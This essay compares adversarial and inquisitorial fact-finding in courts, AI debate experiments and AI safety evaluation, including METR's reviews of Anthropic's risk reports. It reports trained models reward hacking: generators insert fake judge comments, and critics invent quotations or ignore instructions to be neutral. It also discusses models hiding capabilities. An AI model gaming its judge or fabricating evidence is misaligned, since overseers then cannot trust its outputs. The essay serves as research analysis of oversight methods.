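American criminal courts now also face the question of who checks evidence produced by forensic software. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that estimate whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture found at a crime scene. A list it cites includes eight published validation studies of one such program, TrueAllele. The chief executive of the company that sells TrueAllele co-wrote seven of them, and the eighth includes thanks to him and two of his employees for their help. In a prominent 2016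 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same DNA sample.

Abebe and colleagues want defence lawyers to be able to run the software themselves. The lawyers would choose the test cases, such as mixtures like the one in their client's trial, and the kind of error to measure. A program can be accurate for large samples from two people but unreliable for small samples from four, and an average over all cases would hide the difference. A neutral laboratory could run the same tests, but the defendant's lawyer has a stronger reason to look for conditions in which the program fails.

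The proposal by Abebe and colleagues combines adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. The defence needs only access to the program and enough expertise to choose revealing tests, not a laboratory or theory of its own. Many defendants could not pay for even that, and Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that structural barriers in the legal system may keep defence lawyers from carrying out such tests.

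### When a country changes its procedure

Since the early 1990s, most of Latin America has replaced inquisitorial criminal procedures with adversarial ones. Under the old systems, the same judge led a secret investigation and later decided the case, largely from a written file. Defendants had no part in the investigation and normally waited for the outcome in prison. Such a judge was very different from the neutral investigator in the models, who reports to a separate decision maker.

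Concern about human rights and due process drove the reforms more than any evidence about accuracy did. The adversarial procedure also seems to have wide appeal. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that participants in experiments consistently prefer it, whichever system they are used to.

On November 1, 2017, prosecutors in Uruguay took over investigations from judges, who became referees. Cattaneo, Díaz and Titiunik (2025), in *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units*, compared police reports in the 62 neighbourhoods of the capital, Montevideo, just before and after the change. Reports rose 8%, from about 303 a day in the week before the reform to 328 in the week after.

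They had no other country or region as a control group, so they estimated how likely such a rise would be if the reform had no effect. In one test, they assumed that chance had decided which of the weeks before and after the reform came under the new system in each neighbourhood, and the first-week rise was statistically significant. In another, they assumed that the reform could have started up to six days earlier, and the first-week rise was not significant. Over two weeks, the rise was significant in both tests. They found no similar rise around the same date in 2015, 2016 or 2018.

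Reports of crime rose by 33% between the year before the reform and the year after. Cattaneo and colleagues do not attribute this larger rise to the new procedure, since so much else can change in two years. They think actual crime increased in the first weeks, although they can't entirely rule out a change in how people reported it. The new system made plea bargains easier and detention before trial rarer. It also overloaded prosecutors, some of whom had several hundred cases at once. Criminal charges fell from 1,001 in October 2017 to 584 in November.

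These figures do not show whether Uruguay's courts became more or less accurate. Charges could have fallen because prosecutors dropped weak cases against innocent people, or because they had no time to build strong cases against guilty ones. The reform does illustrate that the adversarial procedure needs parties with the capacity to search for evidence. The models include the cost of searching, but rarely a prosecutor who has to divide a working day among hundreds of cases.

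Results elsewhere in the region differ. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which crime rose because the police detected fewer offenders, and another study that found more arrests but no effect on crime.

Research on Mexico comes closer to measuring the quality of the evidence. In *Institutionalized Police Brutality* (2020), Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez used a large survey of prisoners that recorded when and where the police had arrested them. Mexico introduced its new procedure at different times in different places, so they could compare people arrested before and after it reached an area. They found that the reform reduced torture, but that using soldiers and military methods in policing increased it.

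A confession under torture is false evidence created by the investigators, who in most of the models either report honestly or at worst hide what they find. The old procedure gave the police a reason to produce such confessions, because a written file could decide the case. But the Mexican reform also strengthened suspects' legal protections, so having two sides present the evidence may not be what reduced torture. The survey also relies on prisoners' accounts of their own arrests and cannot show how many of them were guilty. To find that out, researchers would need an independent record of the crime, like the film in Damaska's proposed experiment.

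## What experiments with opposed AI systems show

Damaska wanted experiments in which researchers knew the right answer and could compare it with the decision. AI researchers now run many of these, because they want to know whether a person or a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed an adversarial procedure for this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system wins only if the other loses, so systems that train on many such contests should learn to make claims that an informed opponent cannot refute. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

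### Two partisan voices against one

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one criticises the other's answer, before a less capable judge. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned their consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The judge could question the consultant, who could write twice as much per round as each debater.

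In the chemical case, consultancy is like a hearing where only the manufacturer appears, and debate is like one where its rival appears too. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of adding an opponent. It does not compare an adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one, because a consultant, unlike a neutral investigator, defends an assigned answer.

Consultancy can also be a weak baseline. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an earlier experiment in which the AI judge believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whether or not the consultant is right will do no better than chance when half of the assigned answers are wrong. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They still found that judges became more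 accurate as debaters became more skilled, but not as consultants did.

The early results depended on whether the judge could see the evidence. Michael and colleagues had people, many of them student debaters, argue about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which one person argued without an opponent. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so the opponent made no clear difference. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped when the text was hidden from the judge. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none on tasks where the judge could see everything.

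### A critic for a judge who sees everything

When the judge has all the evidence, an opponent can only help the judge check it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model also says whether it agrees with the solution and why.

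They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. If 60.5% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 60.5% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths, and how often judges who ruled correctly had checked the solution for themselves.

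| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in judge's score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

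Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no reliable effect in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

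Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether debate would help if only one held.

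Most of the benefit of debate came from a single critique. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the three judges who had gained from debate still gave the same ruling in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the gain did not come simply from using more computing power.

The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the solution and got no reward for winning. Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. Their result therefore supports giving the judge a capable second opinion, but it is weaker evidence for making the critic an opponent. The arrangement resembles the experiment by Lind and colleagues that paired a partisan law student with a neutral one, where the evidence favoured the partisan's side. The AI critics' mistakes similarly favoured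 the solution, since they approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in correct ones.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment examined whether a critic does better when it tries to win. The group generated many solutions to each problem and selected those that a weaker judge found most convincing. The fishing company did the same when it consulted one expert after another and showed only the highest estimate. On programming problems, selecting from more solutions persuaded the judge more often but made the chosen solution less likely to be correct. Adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the most damaging critiques gave no clear improvement over using ordinary ones. The main experiment had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

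Opposition also added little in an experiment where neither side could contribute new evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared several procedures that used the same passages to check 300 real-world claims. In one, an advocate and a challenger quoted passages, software checked the quotations, and an auditor assessed each one without being told what it was meant to prove. This procedure was right on 153 to 164 claims, because it reached no verdict on almost half of them. A single small model was right on 186. Using the opposed procedure's verdict where it reached one, and the single model's otherwise, raised this to 195. Asking the single model five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 at a similar cost.

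The result depended heavily on which AI model served as auditor and hardly at all on which ones argued the two sides. In the theoretical models of Shin and of Dewatripont and Tirole, the parties help because they have or find evidence that the decision maker lacks, but in this experiment they had nothing to find.

### Judges who start with a belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong. The 507 human participants first chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

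Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. A rough calculation for groups of about 90 and 80 people suggests that the nine-point difference in final scores could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrects people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves them better informed than consultancy does. The improvement after debate fits the finding by Thibaut and colleagues that hearing two speakers weakens an expectation of guilt.

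Combining the judgments of several people helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other did not improve the results further.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that many AI judges had little to gain because they already knew the facts from their training. Debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the early results with hidden texts.

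The researchers instructed some of the AI judges to start from a false view of the subject, then formed panels from copies of the same model. In three-judge panels, a judge who was alone in holding the correct answer after the debate gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the correct one in only 17.7%. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, clearly with seven judges but not with three. These judges discussed the question as equals, without the structure of a debate, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.

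An advocate can also correct a slant in the evidence itself. AI systems that predict criminal verdicts usually read the facts as prosecutors describe them, so they predict guilt too often. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) added an AI defence lawyer that objects at each step of the reasoning. In one test, this cut wrongful convictions from 53% of innocent defendants to 11%, but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% of guilty defendants to 34%. If half of all defendants are innocent, the overall error rate falls from 29% to 22%.

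The change was therefore mostly in who suffers from the errors. A criminal court may welcome that, because it regards wrongful convictions as worse than wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee also tested their system on about 3,400 real South Korean acquittals. It convicted 17% of these defendants, while an earlier system convicted 83%. Because the test included only acquittals, a system that acquitted everyone would get a perfect score.

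### Training AI systems to win

Most of these experiments used existing AI systems and did not reward them for persuading the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added this reward when they trained one model to play two roles on mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, and the critic responds to it. A fixed, weaker judge then votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The generator earns the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic earns 1 − *r*. These are decision-based rewards like those in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

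For comparison, the researchers trained a generator without a critic, which made it a lone interested party. It soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge approved more and more of its answers while fewer of them were correct.

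With a critic, the judge's rulings stayed reliable for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The persistence of the two-point gain matters more than its size, because without a critic the generator's accuracy fell after its peak, and nobody could tell when to stop training on a question without a known answer.

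The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short critique may leave out what the judge needs to understand a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge's rulings more reliable.

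This suggests why rebuttals mattered here but not in the study by Elasky and colleagues. The critics in that study had no reward for bluffing, and the judges who gained from debate checked what they read. A trained critic that faces a weak judge can bluff without penalty unless someone exposes it. In Sanesi and Vaccari's terms, the rebuttal helps by making falsification more costly.

### Could one AI system be the magistrate?

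Michael and colleagues considered an inquisitorial alternative, in which an AI system acts as a neutral magistrate who gathers and presents the evidence. They argued that this assumes the original problem is already solved. Opposed debaters need only a reward for winning, but a magistrate needs a reward for seeking the truth, which its trainers could give only if they could already recognise the truth without a debate.

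Kenton and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. They show that an instruction to be neutral is not enough when the reward favours one side. The researchers told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and objects only to errors that matter, but still gave them more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Early in training, these critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, and they raised the same petty objections as critics told to attack. Generators told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore the instruction, because correct answers won more votes.

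But this result shows what happens when a neutral investigator is rewarded like an advocate. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions to problems whose answers were already known. It learned to do this reasonably well, even on problems outside its training set. Neutral investigators are therefore possible where there are enough questions with known answers, and Tirole's case for advocates is weak there.

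The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI system that learns to answer truthfully when the answers are known will also do so when nobody can check them. If it will not, Michael and colleagues' argument is strong. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, since all of their problems had known answers. Debate faces a similar problem, because a judge who cannot recognise the better argument will reward the wrong debater.

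A magistrate who knows the truth must still convince the decision maker. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct ruling, whichever side that favoured, the critic improved only slowly. They suggest the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade. An inquisitorial procedure with an AI investigator and a weaker judge would have this problem even if the investigator were honest.

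Still, the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment acted roughly as a magistrate, and it improved three of five judges without special training in neutrality. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would train one critic to win and another to be accurate, then test both with the same judge on the same new questions. Kenton and colleagues trained critics of both kinds, but they warn that the results are not directly comparable because the critics had different tasks and opponents.

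### Equal debaters and arguments that nobody can check

Two copies of the same model have the same skill and need the same resources to produce each new argument. Debate between them therefore removes the bias that Daughety and Reinganum trace to unequal sampling costs, and Michael and colleagues make a similar point about lawyers of unequal ability. But the contest can still be unbalanced. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as generator and critic, yet the critic won almost every time until they limited how many words it could use.

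AI systems can produce additional arguments very cheaply, and this could worsen the other bias that Daughety and Reinganum describe, which arises when extreme evidence is available to only one side. If persuasive arguments are easier to find for one answer than for the other, two identical debaters may mislead the judge even when they search equally hard.

Two copies of a model may also make the same mistakes, in which case neither can expose the other's. Using different models does not always solve this problem. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, an auditor from a different family of models did not make the verdicts more accurate.

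The human debates about science fiction stories came close to the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts's benchmark. Both debaters had read the story and wanted opposite rulings, and the software marked exact quotations, so a debater could hide a passage but not fake one. The benchmark predicts no mistakes, yet judges were wrong 16% of the time, partly because some questions were faulty. In 46% of these wrong rulings, the honest debater had not used important evidence well, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In 52% of the wrong rulings in consultancy, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which is the problem the benchmark would lead one to expect.

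Quotations can be verified, unlike the arguments built on them, and many questions have no text to quote. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics, organised by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake, so the honest debater could not expose it.

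Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can rely on an argument like this. The person ignores how convincing the AI system sounds and counts only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers. For example, if the claim is about the product of two large tables of numbers, a quick test with random numbers exposes a wrong product at least half of the time, so a false claim has at most about a 3% chance of surviving five independent tests. Human error limits how many checks are worthwhile. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five only about 90% of the time.

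Even when each part of a claim is easy to check, checking only one part can easily miss an error. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements, but the schedule violates one of them. Checking one requirement at random misses the violation 95% of the time. For a claim about how much harm a chemical does, there may be no test with a known chance of exposing an error, and adding a second debater does not create one.

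## Who should gather the evidence that an AI system is safe

Whether an AI system is safe is another question that no single test can settle, and the people who built it usually know the most about how safe it is. In late 2026, developers test their own models, write up the results and decide what to release. Outsiders check some of this work, mostly at the developer's invitation.

### Who gathers it now

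Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (August 2026) with a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims in that section, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered enough ways things could go wrong. The section also lists limitations and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. It resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

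METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In October 2025, METR (2025) obtained further evidence from the company and found that, on balance, Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 report, finding that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey's size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

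Some reviewers had little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It also reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution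 to the research probably caused most of the increase.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when observed or expected progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible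 cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

More outside checks are on the way. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working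 with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

| Arrangement | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests and risk report | One-sided | Nobody involved gains from finding a danger |
| METR's October review of the misalignment section | One-sided, with an outside reader | The reader depends on what the developer wrote |
| METR's November assessment | Inquisitorial | The developer grants the access and can redact the evidence |
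| Auditors under the White House accord | Inquisitorial in form | The company hires the auditor |
| Outside testers who attack a developer's monitoring system | Adversarial search, but no hearing | The testers examine one safeguard for a few weeks |

The October review resembles the judge who only questions the manufacturer's witness. The attacks in the last row are closer to an adversarial procedure. METR's *Updates* include two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each lasted three weeks, and the testers found new vulnerabilities both times. But nobody in any of these arrangements has the job of arguing, before an independent decision maker, that a system is too dangerous to release.

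### The case for an opponent

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting AI systems "on trial", with a group of outside experts writing a risk case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. A regulator or other evaluator would read it alongside the developer's safety case, hear both sides respond to each other, and then decide whether the system is safe enough.

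Their argument starts from the claim that developers leave things out of their safety arguments. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson observed that such arguments often omit important considerations, and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2. METR's review of the February report also supports the claim, since it found that Anthropic's argument missed one way AI research could speed up substantially.

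The next step in the argument is that a critic who has to argue that a system is dangerous will find what the developer omitted. The evidence for this is weaker, because METR was not acting as an opponent when it found the gap in the February report. However, the law students who bought facts for a client searched hardest when most facts were against them, and a critic of a mostly safe system would be in the same position. The students also made the stronger side's case look weaker than it was, which may be acceptable if releasing a dangerous system is much worse than delaying a safe one.

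The critic must also be as capable as the developer. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators fund competent groups to write them. This condition isn't met today, because nobody funds a permanent critic, and a critic without internal access can test only what the developer has released.

A rival developer would have the expertise and the money, but it may not want to take this role. It would like its competitor's release to fail, but a finding that the competitor's training methods are dangerous could easily apply to its own methods too. The chemical firm whose substitute is closely related to the product under review has the same problem. Anthropic would also be unlikely to show a competitor the evidence that it redacted to avoid helping competitors. People who would suffer from an AI catastrophe have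 an interest in finding danger, but each has too small a stake to pay for a search, like the people who fish downstream.

Finally, the decision maker must be able to judge between the two cases. Clymer and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which consist of outside experts, often hear from members of the public, and vote formally. Discussions that do not involve trade secrets go on the public record. Many of the important facts about an AI system would be trade secrets, so part of a hearing would have to be closed to the public.

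The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an earlier version of such a trial, later called the science court, in 1967. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would present evidence and question each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no stake in it. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group planned an experiment in 1976, but the American government never carried it out. The science court is therefore a precedent for the design, but there is no record of how well it would have worked.

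Kantrowitz's separation of facts from policy would be useful for AI. Whether a model could cause a catastrophe is a factual question, but the public should decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of such a limit. Facts and policy are harder to separate in practice. For instance, METR and Anthropic had to decide what counts as progress before either could ask whether it had doubled, and that decision depended partly on which kind of progress they judged dangerous.

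#### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI researchers who borrowed safety cases from other industries have misunderstood them. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start designing a system, and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. They look for hazards at each stage and change the design to reduce them. AI developers tend to write their safety cases at the end, and in effect argue that the system is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during tests.

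They also criticise risk cases, which authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected. The rejection deserves some weight because these authorities have decades of experience with dangerous systems. But supporters of risk cases originally meant them to replace safety cases, while the proposal for AI is to have both. An authority could reasonably dislike replacing safety cases and still benefit from using the two together.

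The point about timing is more serious for the adversarial procedure, because a critic who first sees a system just before release can argue against releasing it but cannot change how the developer trained it. A company that has already spent heavily on training will also resist bad news more strongly. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to do anyway. A risk case could also become a bureaucratic exercise if the critic writes the same objections each time and the evaluator learns to ignore them. The remedy is to give the critic access during training, when the company can still act on an objection.

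### The case for a neutral investigator

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field is not ready for trials of safety cases. She works at METR, so she has a professional interest in outside investigations. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests without being safe. An opponent can attack a vague claim, but the decision maker will learn little from the exchange. Cotra argues that the field lacks evidence, and that investigators should produce it by forming and testing their own hypotheses.

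If she is right, the models of opposed parties apply only in part. In Shin's model, the parties already have the relevant knowledge, and the decision maker has to extract it from them. An AI developer, however, may not know whether its system is safe either. Dewatripont and Tirole do consider the search for new evidence, but they assume that everyone can recognise the evidence once it is found.

The argument for a neutral investigator also depends on access. Anthropic says that some safety evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows this evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. A company will probably show more to an investigator who also reports good news than to a critic whose job is to stop the release. In November METR reported both good and bad news, agreeing that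 the risk from the July models was low but disagreeing about the threshold.

The investigator may not be neutral. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but the comparison fails in one important respect because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

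METR's criticism of two Anthropic reports suggests that these ties have not stopped it from speaking critically. It also appears well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR relies on the companies for access to their models and free use of them. The auditors in Gujarat reported false readings because factories could replace them, and Anthropic can also choose other evaluators. Unlike those auditors, METR does not need the fee, but if Anthropic replaced it, it would lose its access to the company.

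#### Who checks the investigator?

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and companies can't get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She adds that outsiders have useful incentives, because a catastrophe would hurt them and they would gain less from faster progress than the companies' employees would. But outsiders currently know too little to take much part.

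Her proposal would restore some of the advantages of having an opponent. If an investigator publishes its evidence, anyone who disagrees can use it to argue the other side. The November assessment fell short of this standard. Readers got METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, so they have to trust METR's judgment, which Cotra wanted to avoid.

### Shaded results and withheld evidence

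A small dispute about one number shows how a developer can mislead without lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

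The public statement was defensible and true, but it was too vague to reveal the actual figure of 1.97, which matters because the company's threshold is two. A critic with only the public report could have complained that it was vague but could not have calculated the figure, so access was more useful here than opposition would have been.

Opposition would have been more useful for the next step, interpreting the data. METR's central estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices of method, and it is 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. A developer free to choose its method could have presented 1.1, and a critic could have presented 2.9. A regulator who took the midpoint would have got 2.0, which is close to METR's figure only because the two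 extremes happen to be about equally far from it. METR published the whole range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method.

The redactions are harder to interpret. In Shin's model, a decision maker can count silence against the better-informed party because that party has no innocent reason to hide good news. Anthropic, however, had a reason to redact evidence whether or not it was favourable. A regulator who assumed the worst about every redaction would punish companies for protecting real secrets, but drawing no conclusions from redactions would encourage companies to hide embarrassing facts by calling them secrets.

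METR's right to say where redactions affected its conclusions partly solves the problem, because readers at least know what kind of evidence exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's wording as a sign that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for acceleration, and suggests that Congress subpoena that evidence. A decision maker with the power to see all the evidence in private would not have to guess what a redaction means.

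### If nobody can prove that a system is safe

The developer usually knows far more about its system than anyone else, and Shin's result favours hearing the parties in that situation. Suppose a developer with a 90% chance of knowing the truth and a critic with a 30% chance replace the two firms in the two-state example. If half of all systems are dangerous, a regulator that blocks every system not proved safe is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 20% if it relies on an investigator with a 60% chance of knowing the truth.

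This calculation assumes that a developer that knows its system is safe can prove it, which Clymer and colleagues explain is difficult. Somebody can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by making it perform the dangerous task or a harmless substitute. To prove that the model lacks the capability, the developer must show that no better method would have brought it out and that the model was not hiding it. Danger is therefore much easier to prove than safety for AI, whereas a test could prove either one for chemicals.

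Suppose, then, that the developer can prove the safety of only a third of the safe systems it knows about, or 30% of all safe systems. The critic still exposes 30% of the dangerous ones. The regulator now hears nothing about 70% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones, so it can't infer anything from silence and is wrong 35% of the time. The investigator has the same difficulty proving safety, but it still exposes 60% of the dangerous systems. If the regulator releases a system whenever the investigator finds nothing, it is wrong 20% of the time.

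| Safe systems the developer proves safe | Dangerous systems the critic exposes | Best response to silence | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Block | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | Either | 35% |
| 30% | 60% | Release | 20% |
| 30% | 90% | Release | 5% |

The advantage of hearing the parties therefore depends on what they can prove rather than what they know. If safety is hard to prove, helping the critic find dangers may be the quickest way to improve decisions. Giving the critic the developer's level of access would make the adversarial procedure as accurate as it was in the first row.

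Real dangers are probably rarer and worse than in this example. Suppose that 50 systems in 1,000 are dangerous, and that releasing one of these does 50 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. If the developer proves 30% of the safe systems safe and the critic exposes 30% of the dangerous ones, the regulator gets no evidence on 665 safe systems and 35 dangerous ones. Releasing them all would do 1,750 units of damage, and blocking them all would do 665. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the developer, although 95% of the systems blocked for lack of proof would be safe. The critic would have to expose more than about 73% of the dangerous systems before its silence justified a release.

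Such a burden would be hard to maintain, because developers would point out, correctly, that almost every system the regulator blocked was harmless. The regulator could answer only with better evidence, either from developers who had found ways to prove safety or from a critic good enough at finding problems that its failure to find any would be reassuring.

### Cheaper tests and higher stakes

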